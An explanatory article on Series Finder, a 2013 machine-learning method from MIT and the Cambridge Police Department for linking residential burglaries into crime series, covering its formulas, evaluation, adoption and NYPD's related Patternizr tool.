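# Series Finder: Cynthia Rudin's crime-pattern detection work with the Cambridge Police Department

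## What problem did the Cambridge police bring to Rudin's group?

Series Finder is a machine-learning method that searches a police database for break-ins probably committed by the same person or group. Tong Wang, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and her supervisor, Cynthia Rudin, developed it with Daniel Wagner and Rich Sevieri of the police department in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They published it in 2013, most fully in the conference paper *Learning to Detect Patterns of Crime*. An analyst gives the program a seed, a few burglaries that already look linked, and the program adds similar ones from the database.

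A crime series, or pattern, is a set of crimes committed by the same person or group. The whole project concerns housebreaks, the Cambridge police's term for residential burglaries.

### The analyst's task

Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Detecting Patterns of Crime with Series Finder*, a two-page companion to the conference paper, that "the job of a crime analyst is to find patterns of crime." The analyst reads each day's crime reports and compares them with older ones, looking for enough in common to suggest a single offender. The analyst hopes to recognise a modus operandi (M.O.), the habits an offender repeats from one crime to the next. Wang and colleagues called this daily reading the most common and most successful way of finding a series.

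Cambridge analysts spent hours in computer databases trying to figure out one suspect's habits, according to the City of Cambridge's *Cambridge Police Look at Math to Solve Crimes*, a web page that carries part of a Boston Globe story. A search could take days or weeks and still miss a connection between crimes, according to the University of Iowa's *UI researcher uses analytics to help police figure out where criminals will* (2017), a news story about Wang's later career. The number of reports helps explain why. The city logged about 490 housebreaks a year in the decade that the project studied, so an analyst had to compare each new report with roughly that many from the previous twelve months, considering the time, the address, the means of entry and several other points at once.

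*A Recommendation Engine to Aid in Identifying Crime Patterns* (Chohlas-Wood and Levine, 2019) describes the difficulty of finding patterns by hand at the New York Police Department, for which Chohlas-Wood and Levine built a related tool. An investigator reads a report and tries to remember a similar one. Investigators spend most of their limited time on recent crimes in their own precincts, so they find it especially hard to spot a series that crosses precinct lines or stretches over many months. Search engines help a little, but police typically use them to look for exact matches in a field, and offenders rarely repeat their crimes in exactly the same way.

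Exact matching is even harder for burglaries, because the residents are usually out and can often tell police only that someone broke in between, say, 9:45 a.m. and 4:30 p.m. There are seldom witnesses. According to the City of Cambridge page, police nationally solve no more than 13 percent of residential burglaries.

Finding a series improves those odds because it lets detectives pool evidence. One burglary may leave almost no evidence, but ten by the same person may yield a partial description from one street and camera footage from another. The University of Iowa story gives the example of detectives checking security cameras near several linked scenes to see whether the same people appear. If the series is still going, police may also be able to prevent the next break-in. Chohlas-Wood and Levine add that when officers make an arrest, they can close several investigations together and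 prosecutors can bring more accurate charges.

### Series, hotspots and near-repeats

By 2013 police already had software for finding concentrations of crime. A hotspot is a small area with many crimes, and a near-repeat is a crime that happens soon after another and close to it. Both depend on where and when crimes happen, not on who commits them, so a computer can estimate them from dates and addresses alone. Wang and colleagues noted that much of the research by the group behind PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction package, had focused on hotspots and near-repeats.

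Calling a set of crimes a series means claiming that the same offender committed them, and dates and addresses may not be enough to show that. In the conference paper's example, one person breaks into houses around different parts of East Cambridge over one season, always through unlocked doors and always between noon and 2 p.m. on a weekday. The burglar sometimes ransacks the house, and the residents are sometimes at home. The break-ins are too spread out to form a hotspot, and too far apart in both time and space to count as near-repeats. The hour alone wouldn't identify this burglar either, since Wang and colleagues found that Cambridge housebreaks in general peak at around 1 to 2 p.m. The combination of unlocked doors, weekdays and a narrow time slot marks these crimes as one person's work, and an analyst has to notice it while ignoring the details that vary.

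A later experiment on Cambridge records suggests that the difference matters in practice. Li and Wang (2018), in *Next Hit Predictor*, held back the last crime in each of 55 series and tried to predict where it had happened. They divided a map of the city into squares as small as 70 metres on a side and ranked them by risk. Rankings based on the same offender's earlier break-ins did far better than a ranking based only on past crime across the whole city, which did very poorly. Fifty-five predictions is a small sample, but the results are consistent with burglars having their own preferences about where to work.

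### Three police uses of data

All of this is called "predictive policing", a confusing label because the definition that Chohlas-Wood and Levine quote includes solving past crimes as well as preventing future ones. The term covers at least three different activities.

Linking past crimes is what Series Finder does. Its output is a list of old reports for an analyst to read.

Place-based forecasting estimates where crime is likely to happen next, usually so that commanders can decide where to send patrols. The best-known objection is that it can create a feedback loop. As Science News explained in *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, officers who patrol an area heavily may record more crime there simply because they are present, and those records are then used to direct the next patrols.

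Scoring people means estimating how likely a person is to commit a crime or become involved in one. Courts use such scores in sentencing, for example. Rudin has worked on this too. Duke University's profile *Cynthia Rudin* (2016) describes risk scores that she and two students built from a study of more than 38,000 released prisoners.

These tasks carry different risks. A bad link wastes an analyst's time or, worse, leads police to attribute an extra burglary to the wrong suspect. A bad forecast sends officers to the wrong streets, and a bad score can keep someone in prison. The tasks can overlap, though. Li and Wang forecast crime locations from series that analysts had already linked, a natural next step for a police department once it has the links.

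### How the collaboration began

In 2012, Wagner and Sevieri of the Cambridge Police Department went to the MIT Sloan School of Management and proposed an experiment in using advanced mathematics to detect crime patterns. Wagner was a lieutenant who ran the department's crime analysis unit, and Sevieri was its strategic analysis coordinator.

Accounts of the department's motive differ somewhat. According to the Duke University profile, burglaries were rising in Cambridge and analysts were struggling to narrow down suspects. In the University of Iowa story, the worry was losing Sevieri, who was nearing the end of a 30-year career and whose younger colleagues knew how much they would miss his ability to spot a crime series. Wang recalled that Sevieri could tell from the way a person stood whether they were carrying a gun. Part of the aim was to get some of his knowledge into software before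 he left.

Wang and Rudin asked him which factors had mattered most when he decided that break-ins belonged together. His answers included the neighbourhood, the time of day, the method of entry and the weather. They also asked whether an offender favoured houses or apartments, took one particular kind of item, or ransacked the place. The 2013 papers do not list the weather or the type of property stolen among their attributes.

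Wang trained the program on the department's records. Rudin, an applied mathematician whose other projects include ranking New York City's manholes by their risk of fire or explosion, supervised Wang's doctorate and funded the work from her grants. Wagner's unit provided the records and the series its analysts had already identified, and Sevieri contributed experience. At the end, the unit's analysts judged the program's suggestions.

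### The Cambridge data

The 2013 study used 4,855 housebreaks that the Crime Analysis Unit recorded between 1997 and 2006. For each one the database could hold:

- the location, the date and the day of the week
- the time, either exact or as a window
- where the burglar got in (front door, rear door, ground-floor window) and how (by prying, for instance, or breaking)
- the type of premises, whether the burglar ransacked them, and whether residents were there
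- information about any suspect and about the victim, which in the paper's one printed example consists of race and sex

Many entries are blank or "unknown", the suspect field above all.

Analysts had also labelled 51 series from the same years by hand. These labels gave Wang and Rudin examples to learn from and a standard to test against, but they recorded the analysts' judgement rather than proof of who committed each crime. A housebreak that analysts hadn't assigned to a series might be a one-off or part of a series that nobody had spotted.

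The 2013 papers do not give the total number of crimes in the 51 series. Li and Wang, working with a slightly larger version of the same decade's records, counted 682 serial crimes in 55 series among 4,916 housebreaks. About one housebreak in seven belonged to a known series, and the average series had about twelve crimes. Completing a series of that size from two known crimes therefore means finding about ten reports among thousands, most of which belong to no known series.

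Later accounts give a bigger number but disagree about the years it covers. The Duke University profile ties Series Finder to more than 7,000 break-ins between 1997 and 2011. The Tippie College of Business (2017), Wang's department at Iowa, also gave more than 7,000 but put them between 1997 and 2006. That cannot be right if the published counts for those years, 4,855 and 4,916, are correct. The Duke version is plausible, since fifteen years at the earlier rate would produce about 7,300 housebreaks. The researchers also had later records by 2013, because the conference paper includes a chart of burglary times that runs to 2012.

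The most likely explanation is that the larger figure comes from a second study by the same four people, *Finding Patterns with a Rotten Core* (2015), and that university press offices conflated the two. The second study, by Wang, Rudin and colleagues, used a different method to look for series. This explanation is a guess, because the 2015 abstract gives no count, and the abstract of Wang's doctoral thesis, *Finding patterns in features and observations* (2016), describes both methods as tested on "a decade's worth" of data, which doesn't fit fifteen years well. The results published in 2013 are certainly based on the 4,855.

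### What earlier methods lacked

Wang and colleagues knew of very few earlier attempts to detect specific series automatically, and they criticized them bluntly. Dahbur and Muscarello had published a system in 2003 that used Kohonen networks, a type of neural network that sorts similar records into groups, and then applied hand-made rules to correct the results. Someone had to bundle attributes together in advance, and the system treated every attribute in a bundle as equally important. The network also could not group a break-in at 11:50 p.m. with one at 12:10 a.m., however alike they were in other ways, so the rules had to correct this.

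In 2006, Nath used clustering, which divides records into groups of similar items, and had detectives choose how much weight to give each attribute. Wang and Rudin thought a computer could learn better weights from series that police had already solved or assembled, and they later used weights from the Cambridge analysts as a baseline to beat. Papers by Brown and Hagen and by Lin and Brown measured the similarity between crimes, but their methods also did not learn from past series.

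These complaints rest on the view that each burglar is fairly consistent but burglars differ from one another, so a single fixed measure of similarity will suit some series and miss others. A burglar's habits can also change. A novice may start by forcing doors with his body and later bring a tool to pry them open. Standard clustering handles this badly because it requires every member of a group to be close to the group's centre. It is also a poor fit for a database in which most crimes belong to no group. These critics had a rival method to offer, but their points about the midnight problem and the hand-set weights are specific enough to check against the older papers.

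An analyst also needs to see why a program has linked two crimes before deciding whether to believe it. An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can read and check, while a black box is one whose workings are secret or too complicated to follow. Goh and Rudin (2015), in *Cascaded High Dimensional Histograms*, give a made-up example of an interpretable model, in which a burglary belongs to a group that makes up 20 percent of all burglaries if the premises are a residence, the owner is out and the burglar came in by a window.

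## How does Series Finder decide which break-ins belong together?

Series Finder builds a series one housebreak at a time, starting from the seed and adding whichever candidate is most similar to the crimes already in the series. Most of the method consists of defining "similar". In the 2013 conference paper, Wang and colleagues first scored how alike two crimes are in a single respect. They then combined those scores into one number for the pair, and combined the pair numbers into one number for how similar a crime is to a whole series. A person could do these calculations by hand for a few crimes.

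### Scoring one attribute

An attribute similarity is a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two crimes are in one respect, such as time of day. Wang and colleagues mention 13 such measures in the shorter 2013 paper.

Some attributes come in categories, such as the type of premises or whether the burglar ransacked the place. Two crimes that differ on one of these score 0. Two that agree get this score:

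s = 1 − the sum of n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of crimes in the collection, and n is the number that share a given value. The sum covers the matched value and every other value that is equally common or rarer. Each term is the chance that two crimes drawn at random would both have that value, so the sum is the chance that they would match on a value at least as rare as the one observed.

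Suppose residents were home in 10 of 100 burglaries. Two "home" cases get a similarity score of 1 − (10 × 9)/(100 × 99), or 0.99. For two "not home" cases, the calculation counts both values, so the score is only 1 − (10 × 9 + 90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 0.18. Most burglars wait until the house is empty, so sharing that feature makes two break-ins only slightly similar.

This is a simplified version of a measure by Goodall. Wang and colleagues did not specify which values the sum covers. The definition used here comes from *Similarity Measures for Categorical Data* (Chandola, Boriah and Kumar, 2007), which compares 14 such measures. Counting the matched value alone would raise the second score only to 0.19.

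Wang and colleagues also did not explain what happens when both entries are blank, which is common in the suspect field. If the program treats "unknown" like any other value, a match on it adds little to the similarity score because the value is so common.

### Comparing times that nobody knows exactly

Time of day is harder, because the police often know only a window in which a break-in happened. Wang and colleagues used the whole window. Taking the midpoint would have been simpler, treating a burglary between 9:45 a.m. and 4:30 p.m. as one at 1:07 p.m., but they thought this might introduce bias.

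They first estimated how housebreaks are spread over the day. They drew a smooth curve from the crimes with exact times, using a bell-shaped kernel with a bandwidth of one hour. For crimes known only to fall within a time window, they made a second curve by multiplying the first, at each moment, by the smoothed share of windows that included that moment. They then averaged the two curves, weighting each by its number of records. As a check, they compared the result with a published chart for Portland, Oregon, which spread each burglary evenly over its window. The two cities had similar profiles, including a dip around 6 to 7 a.m., but differed slightly in the evening.

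To compare two housebreaks, the program considers every possible pair of times within the two windows. It averages the gaps between them, giving more weight to the times of day when burglaries are more common. If the police know both times exactly, the average is just the gap. The score then falls off exponentially:

s = exp(−average gap / 120 minutes)

Two break-ins with exact times score 0.37 if they are two hours apart and 0.14 if they are four hours apart. Break-ins at 11:50 p.m. and 12:10 a.m. score 0.85 if the program counts the gap as 20 minutes. Wang and colleagues imply that it does by criticizing an older system for failing at midnight.

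Two burglaries score lower when their times are uncertain. Suppose both have the same eight-hour window and, for simplicity, that each was equally likely to happen at any moment in it. The average gap between them is 2 hours 40 minutes and the score is 0.26, lower than for two burglaries with exact times two hours apart. That seems right, since identical wide windows may only mean that the residents of both homes work similar hours.

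The other numerical attributes use the same formula with their own scales in place of the 120 minutes. Wang and colleagues did not publish those scales.

### From attributes to a pair of crimes

The similarity of two crimes, written γ (gamma), is a weighted average of their attribute similarities:

γ = (λ₁η₁s₁ + λ₂η₂s₂ + …) / (λ₁η₁ + λ₂η₂ + …)

Series Finder gives each attribute two weights. The pattern-general weight λ (lambda) measures how much the attribute usually matters, and the program learns it from past series. The pattern-specific weight η (eta) measures how much the attribute matters in the series being built. It is the average similarity, on that attribute, between the crimes already in the series, so if they all share a means of entry, η for means of entry is high.

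In an invented example with two attributes, λ is 0.6 for location and 0.4 for means of entry. The two seed crimes are far apart, so they score 0.2 on location, but the burglar got in the same way both times, so they score 0.9 on means of entry. Multiplying each λ by its score gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for location and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for means of entry. Dividing each product by their total gives combined weights of 0.25 and 0.75.

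Candidate A happened close to the first seed crime, but the burglar got in differently. Candidate B happened across town with a matching method of entry.

| | Location | Means of entry | γ with λ alone | γ with combined weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Candidate B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.725 |

A scores higher with λ alone, because location usually matters more. But this burglar travels and keeps to one method, so B scores much higher with the combined weights.

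The two 2013 papers define η slightly differently. The example follows the shorter paper, which divides by the number of distinct pairs of crimes. The longer paper's formula also pairs each crime with itself, which brings the weights closer together. If a crime scores 1 against itself, the combined weights become about 0.49 and 0.51, and B still has the higher score, 0.56 to 0.49.

An unusual habit counts twice under this scheme because it raises both the attribute similarity and the weight η, which is an average of attribute similarities. If every crime in a series took place with the residents at home, a candidate that matches contributes 0.99 × 0.99 for that attribute, before λ and the final division are applied. If the residents were always out, a match contributes 0.18 × 0.18, about a thirtieth as much. An analyst would probably also give more weight to a match on an unusual habit.

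### From a pair to a whole series

A candidate may closely resemble some crimes in the series and hardly resemble others. Wang and colleagues combined the n separate similarities like this:

S = ((γ₁^d + γ₂^d + … + γₙ^d) / n)^(1/d)

The number d, called the "degree of dynamics", is at least 1. At d = 1 the formula is a plain average, so a new break-in has to resemble most of the series. As d grows, the largest similarities dominate, and a close resemblance to a few crimes is enough.

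In a series of two crimes, one candidate might have similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to them, and a second might have 0.55 to both. At d = 1, the second candidate scores higher, by 0.55 to 0.50. By d = 2, the first scores higher, with 0.64, and at d = 5 it reaches 0.78, while the second stays at 0.55.

This allows for changes in a burglar's M.O. When a novice switches from bodily force to a tool, the tenth break-in may look like the eighth and ninth but nothing like the first. A high d lets the program add it anyway. The risk is that the series can change gradually, with each crime resembling the last few, until it includes break-ins by two different burglars. Wang and colleagues described the choice of d as a balance between following changes and keeping the series stable and compact.

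### Growing the series

The candidates are usually the housebreaks within a year of the seed. At Cambridge's rate of about 490 a year, that means roughly 500 to 1,000 reports, depending on whether the program searches in one direction or both. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Score every candidate against the current series and tentatively add the one with the highest S.
2. Recompute η from the enlarged series.
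3. Compute the cohesion, which is the average similarity S of each crime in the series to the rest of it.
4. If the cohesion is still at or above a cutoff, keep the new crime and go back to step 1. Otherwise remove it and stop.

In the invented example, the two seed crimes have a similarity of 0.725, which is also the seed's cohesion. If B matches each of them as well as they match each other, the program adds B, and the weights and cohesion stay the same.

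Suppose A is the best candidate left. It is close to the first seed crime but scores only 0.2 on location and 0.1 on means of entry against the other two. Adding it would cut η for means of entry from 0.9 to 0.5 and move the combined weights to 0.49 and 0.51. With d = 1, cohesion would fall to 0.41. When Cambridge analysts reviewed the program's output, Wang and colleagues set the cutoff at 80 percent of the seed's cohesion, which would be 0.58 here. The program therefore removes A and returns a series of three crimes.

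Other software expands lists from a few examples in much the same way. *A Statistical Learning Theory Framework for Supervised Pattern Discovery* (Huggins and Rudin, 2013) describes a search that starts with two Boston festivals and should return other large annual events in the city. According to Wang and colleagues, such methods do not adapt as the list grows, whereas Series Finder recomputes η after each addition. They kept the distinction between general and specific similarity in their 2015 method, and wrote in the paper's abstract that the specific kind "cannot be learned" from past series.

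The loop never removes a crime after adding it, so a wrong one added early changes η for every later choice. The quality of the seed therefore matters a great deal, especially when the seed has only two crimes and each η rests on a single comparison.

### Learning the general weights

Wang and colleagues had the program search for the λ that best reproduced the series that analysts had already labelled. They judged each attempt by two standard measures:

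- Recall is the share of the true series that the program finds.
- Precision is the share of the program's suggested series that really belongs to it.

If a series has ten crimes and the program returns eight, six of them correct, recall is 0.6 and precision is 0.75. A program could get perfect recall by returning the whole database, so it needs both measures. Wang and colleagues scored each training series as

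gain = recall + β × precision

where β (beta) sets how much precision matters relative to recall. They added up the gains over all the training series and looked for the λ that made the total, G, as large as possible. No weight may be negative, and the weights must sum to 1.

The program searches for the best weights by coordinate ascent. It starts with random weights and changes one at a time, trying different values while holding the others fixed and keeping the best. After going through all the weights, it goes through them again, and it stops when a full pass changes nothing. Each trial takes a lot of computation because a new weight can change which crimes the program adds and in what order, so it has to grow the training series again to compute G.

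Because the problem is non-convex, G can have several peaks, and this procedure only climbs, so it may finish on a low one. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the procedure from different random starting points. The fastest run converged after 14 iterations.

They also tested how much the exact weights matter by varying each one from 65 to 135 percent of its best value while holding the others fixed. Changing one weight by 10 to 15 percent changed G by at most about 5 or 6 percent, so a slightly wrong weight does little harm to performance. But quite different sets of weights might also perform almost equally well, so small differences in the weights may not be good evidence of how burglars behave.

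### What the theory guarantees

A method of this kind that does well on old series may not do well on new ones, and Huggins and Rudin studied how large the difference can be. They assumed that each series comes independently from the same unknown source, but allowed the crimes within a series to depend on one another, as one burglar's crimes do. They proved that if no series exceeds a fixed size, the error on training series is probably close to the expected error on new ones. Part of the margin depends on how flexible the method is, and the rest shrinks with the square root of the number of training series. A slightly weaker result holds if very large series are possible but extremely rare.

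They called Series Finder "extremely similar" to the algorithm they analysed, though it used a slightly different measure of error. The guarantee is also very loose for a data set as small as Cambridge's. Even if the largest of the 51 series had only 13 crimes, with equal weight on the two kinds of error and 95 percent confidence, one term of the bound alone would exceed 10, although the error can never exceed 1. Getting that term below 1 would take nearly 6,000 series. The theorem also does not guarantee that coordinate ascent finds the best weights or that the analysts labelled the series correctly. The theorem supports the general approach, but the evidence that Series Finder works has to come from tests.

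### What an analyst can read and check

The most direct check is to read the suggested reports and decide whether each one fits. The order in which the program adds crimes also helps, because it adds the closest match first, so later additions are usually more doubtful.

The weights show what M.O. the program inferred. For one series from 2004, Wang and colleagues drew the general weights, λ, as red bars and the combined weights as blue bars beside them. A taller blue bar means that the attribute matters more for this burglar than for burglars in general. In the invented example, location would have a red bar at 0.6 and a blue bar at 0.25, while means of entry would have a red bar at 0.4 and a blue bar at 0.75. An analyst who knows that the burglar changed methods halfway through the series could immediately dispute these weights.

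Because γ is a weighted average, an analyst can also see how much each feature contributes to any link's score. B's score of 0.725 consists of 0.05 from location and 0.675 from means of entry. Rudin's publication list at Duke University, *Papers & Code*, links to the code.

The origin of λ is harder to follow, because the only explanation for a value of 0.6 rather than 0.5 is that a search over many trial values ended there. Huggins and Rudin explain that a large λ for location means location is important in deciding whether crimes form a series. That is a fair rough guide, but the attribute scores do not all have the same range. A large weight on an attribute where most matches score 0.18 may have less effect than a modest weight on one where they score 0.9.

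People also chose several of the numbers that shape the result. Wang and colleagues did not publish their values for d or β, saying only that they chose d "appropriately". They published the 80 percent cutoff, the one-hour smoothing and the 120-minute scale without deriving them. A different d or cutoff could put a burglary into a suspect's series or leave it out. Each number has a clear meaning, though, so an analyst with access to the program could change one and see which crimes enter or leave the series.

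Series Finder is interpretable in the sense that, once its weights and settings are fixed, a person can trace how it reached a particular suggestion. The fitting that produced the weights is much harder to inspect.

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the program processes information much as analysts do instinctively, but neither of the 2013 papers uses the word "interpretable". The abstract of Wang's 2016 thesis repeats the comparison with analysts and uses "interpretability" only for a separate set of models built from short rules. In 2021, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) listed the Cambridge work among Rudin's applications of interpretable machine learning when it announced a $1 million award to her.

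## How well did it work, and did police take it up?

Series Finder beat six standard methods on old Cambridge records, and the department's analysts accepted most of the break-ins it suggested. There is no good public evidence that Cambridge police made it part of their daily work, but the New York Police Department reused some of it in a tool called Patternizr.

### The benchmark

Wang and colleagues trained the program on 35 of the 51 labelled series and tested it on the other 16. They gave it the first two crimes in each test series, and it kept adding housebreaks until it had found the rest of the series. They didn't use the cohesion cutoff, so the test measured only whether the program added the true members early or after many unrelated break-ins.

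They scored each list in two ways. Average precision looks at each point where a true member of the pattern appears, takes the share of crimes listed so far that belong, and averages those shares. Reciprocal rank gives a true member 1 point for coming first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, then divides the total by the most points a list of that length could get. Suppose the program adds five crimes, and the first, second and fifth belong. Average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/5)/3, or 0.87, and reciprocal rank is 0.74. If the true members came third, fourth and fifth instead, the scores would drop to 0.48 and 0.34.

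Three of the six rival methods were nearest-neighbour searches, which repeatedly add the crime closest to the series. The other three used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every crime in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The three versions of each approach measured closeness by the most similar pair of crimes, the least similar pair or the average of all pairs. All six methods used the same attribute similarities as Series Finder but combined them with fixed weights that the Crime Analysis Unit chose from experience.

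Wang and colleagues reported that Series Finder had a "substantial advantage" on both measures, but they tested it on only 16 series and published box plots without the averages. The reason for the advantage is also unclear, because the competing methods lacked both weights learned from past series and pattern-specific weights, and either could explain the difference. Running Series Finder with the analysts' weights in place of λ would have helped to separate the two effects, but neither 2013 paper reports such a run.

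The scores improved when the seed had three crimes instead of two, and again when it had four. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the extra crimes making the M.O. clearer. But the paper does not make clear whether the scores counted seed crimes as correct finds. If they did, part of the improvement may be automatic. Either way, the program is weakest at the start of a series, when an analyst has only two linked break-ins and could probably use the most help.

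### The analysts' review

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the program could correct the police department's own lists. They learned λ from all the labelled series, grew each series from two of its crimes and stopped at the cohesion cutoff. For nine of the results, crime analysts then reviewed every crime in the original series or on the program's list and decided which ones belonged.

Not counting the seeds, the program found 52 crimes that were already in the series and that the analysts confirmed. It added nine that police had missed and left out eight that the analysts now agreed did not belong. It also made nine mistakes, leaving out three crimes that did belong and adding six that the analysts rejected.

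The same counts can be used to score the original police lists:

| | Crimes listed, besides the seeds | Confirmed on review | Share of all 64 confirmed crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original police lists | 63 | 55 (87%) | 86% |
| Series Finder | 67 | 61 (91%) | 95% |

The program did slightly better than the analysts' earlier work, mainly because it missed fewer crimes, but the gains were uneven. It added no new crimes to three of the nine series, and half of its correct exclusions came from a single series.

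These figures probably overstate the program's accuracy. It had learned λ from series that included these nine, so it was not tested on unseen data. The analysts considered only crimes that police or the program had already picked out, so a housebreak that both had missed could not lower the 95 percent figure. The standard was again the analysts' judgement, not convictions. The paper does not report whether the analysts knew which crimes the program had proposed, and knowing this could have influenced them.

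### A series from 2004

One of the nine series shows how such a correction could affect a suspect. Between 7 January and 25 February 2004, Mid-Cambridge had a run of apartment break-ins, mostly on weekdays during working hours. Starting from two of them, Series Finder found seven others on the police list and two that police had not linked to the series. Those two both happened on Thursday 19 February, when someone pried open apartment doors while the residents were out.

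The program's weights fit the details of the case. Timing counted for more than usual because the break-ins happened almost every week. Distance and means of entry counted for less because the crimes were fairly spread out and the burglar did not always use the same method to get in.

Series Finder also excluded a break-in on Saturday 31 January that police had put in the series, and the analysts agreed. The record of that break-in listed a black male suspect. Only one of the 11 remaining crimes had a suspect description, which was of a white man. Wang and colleagues concluded that the exclusion "indicates that the offender is a white male, rather than a black male."

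That is a lot to infer from one description. The description came from a Sunday break-in, the only weekend crime left in the series, and if that break-in does not belong either, the series has no suspect description. The reasoning may also be slightly circular, since the program compared suspect information among other attributes, although it gave that information little weight here. It is safer to conclude that police had reason to doubt that the man described on 31 January was connected to the other break-ins.

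The reporter Maria Cramer made a stronger claim in a Boston Globe feature, which a blog reposted as *Sunday Globe Special* (2013). She wrote that the program had ruled out a suspect, when it had actually ruled out a burglary.

### Searching without a seed

Series Finder can only extend a series that someone has already started to notice. In their 2015 paper, Wang and colleagues tried to remove that requirement. They assumed that every series has at least one "core", a set of crimes so similar that they reveal the offender's M.O. Their method builds a graph linking generally similar crimes, then finds cores using integer linear programming, a technique for finding the best set of whole-number choices, such as 1 for yes or 0 for no, within fixed limits. It then merges the cores into full series, since a burglar who changed methods halfway through, for example, might leave two. The method could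 miss a burglar who never repeated himself closely, because he might leave no core. Wang describes the results of both methods as "promising" in the thesis abstract.

If university press offices did confuse the two studies, that may also explain some of their stories about Series Finder. According to the Duke University profile, Series Finder linked ten break-ins in the Cambridgeport neighbourhood over six months that analysts had thought were unrelated. Series Finder needs a seed, so it could not have found that series unless someone had already suspected that at least two of the crimes were linked. The 2015 method could have found the series without that suspicion, although the profile does not mention that method.

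The same profile describes a blind test in which the program found a series that had taken analysts six months to find. In the University of Iowa article, Wang said the program "right away" connected break-ins in west and east Cambridge that Sevieri had needed months to spot. Both accounts end with Sevieri, or "the senior analyst", shaking hands with the researchers, so they probably describe the same event. The result is encouraging, but it involves only one series and rests on the recollections of the people who built the program. Neither 2013 paper describes the test.

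### Did Cambridge use it?

As of August 2013, police had not caught anyone with Series Finder. Cramer reported that the department was still testing it and had not yet made it part of regular investigations, which was the goal. Wagner said that if his unit could start using it regularly, it could be "very significant" and would help them find series they might otherwise miss. Sevieri cautioned that it might not let police say with certainty that one person had committed a whole set of crimes, but he thought enough linked cases could still persuade a prosecutor to go to court.

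Later documents do not show that the department reached its goal. Wagner and Sevieri's unit produced the Cambridge Police Department's *2013 Annual Crime Report*, which describes a series of housebreaks in Cambridgeport that September and October. Police arrested a suspect in November, and according to the report, fingerprints and video surveillance connected him to the series. Housebreaks across the city fell by 22 percent that year, from 420 to 327. Commercial burglaries, which Series Finder did not cover, fell by 20 percent, so the drop in housebreaks is not evidence that the program worked.

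The City of Cambridge's *Annual Surveillance Reports* (2020) lists nine technologies for the police's crime analysts and detectives, and Series Finder is not among them. This is weak evidence that the police weren't using it, since a program that only searches existing police reports might not count as surveillance technology. The Cambridge Police Department's current policy, *Crime Analysis* (2025), still makes finding crime series a main goal of the crime analysis unit's daily work. The tools it names are spreadsheets, mapping systems and statistical software.

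Cambridge may have used Series Finder informally, but it probably never became a standard tool there. The best evidence comes from New York, where Chohlas-Wood and Levine cited the Cambridge research in 2019 and wrote that they knew of no police force that had put such an algorithm into regular use before New York's. The reason Cambridge didn't isn't public. The unit that produced its 2013 crime report consisted of Wagner, Sevieri, two analysts and two interns, so it may have had nobody to maintain research software.

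### Other research on linking crimes

Other researchers kept working on the problem. *A Statistical Approach to Crime Linkage* (2014) distinguishes sorting a whole database into series from finding more crimes for a series that police already know about. Series Finder does the second. The paper suggests that investigators could also question a suspect about the other crimes found this way.

Its measure of similarity is a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the observed similarities would be if one offender committed both crimes with how likely they would be if different offenders did. Unlike Series Finder's scores, a Bayes factor can be read directly as the strength of the evidence. The paper also notes that in clustering methods, as in Series Finder, each added crime can affect which ones are added next.

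Porter and Reich made their own model for identifying crime series easier for police to try. They wrote it in R, a free programming language for statistics, and gave the software away to police departments and researchers, according to the American Statistical Association's news release *Statistical model helps police identify crime series; speeds apprehension of perpetrators* (2015).

### Patternizr

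The NYPD had the same problem on a much larger scale, with about 72,000 burglaries, robberies and grand larcenies in 2016. Chohlas-Wood and Levine spent about two years developing Patternizr for these three crime types. An investigator chooses one crime as the seed and presses a "Patternize" button. The program shows a ranked list of the crimes most likely to belong to the same pattern as the seed, ten at a time.

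Some of the measures behind the ranking came from Cambridge. Chohlas-Wood and Levine credited the 2013 conference paper for their methods of comparing dates, locations and categories, and their score for matching categories is identical. They said they also took the time-of-day measure directly from the paper, but their description differs slightly. Patternizr rates two crimes an hour apart as more alike if they happened at a time of day when crime is rare, while the Cambridge formula gives any two exact times an hour apart the same score. The NYPD version also leaves out whether two crimes happened in the same precinct, to encourage matches across precinct lines.

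Patternizr combines these measures in a new way, using random forests, each a collection of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree checks a series of features of a pair of crimes, such as how far apart they were, and votes on whether they belong together. The votes produce a score from 0 to 1. The trees can also learn different rules for different crimes, since pickpockets, for instance, may stay around one street corner while shoplifters work across the city.

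Patternizr lacks Series Finder's most distinctive feature, its pattern-specific weights. It also compares every crime with the original seed instead of growing a series. The analyst then filters the list and decides which crimes belong.

Chohlas-Wood and Levine trained it on roughly 10,000 series for each crime type from 2006 to 2015, compared with 51 series in Cambridge. Most pairs of crimes in a big city are far apart in space and time, so a model trained on random pairs could do well using little besides distance and time. To prevent this, they included many unrelated pairs that were close together, and adjusted the mix until the other features mattered about as much as distance and time.

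For each crime type, they then tested the program on 150 series that it had not seen, starting from one crime in each:

| | Series fully rebuilt | At least one match in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 37% | 82% |
| Robbery | 26% | 78% |
| Grand larceny | 27% | 76% |

A series counts as "fully rebuilt" if the program ranked every other crime in it above every unrelated crime in the database. About a third of the test series met this demanding standard. The program also usually ranked true matches higher than did a simple imitation of an investigator reading reports from the same precinct, starting with those closest in time to the seed. Chohlas-Wood and Levine did not compare the program with Series Finder, so the results do not show which works better.

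Distance, days apart and the text of the police report were among the most important features for all three crime types. The 2013 Cambridge papers do not list the report's text among their attributes, so Series Finder may have missed some of the most useful evidence.

Patternizr also does not use suspects' race or gender. Location can stand in for race, so the features that show which part of the city a pair of crimes came from use squares more than nine miles wide. Chohlas-Wood and Levine checked the results on 5 to 10 million pairs for each crime type. Among pairs that scored above 0.5, no racial group appeared in the suspect descriptions more often than in random pairs, allowing for sampling error. This check cannot show whether the underlying police records were biased. The developers also ran it themselves, but Campus Safety Magazine's *NYPD Develops Algorithm to Help Spot Crime Patterns*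 reported that Christopher Dunn of the New York Civil Liberties Union called for independent audits before police use such systems.

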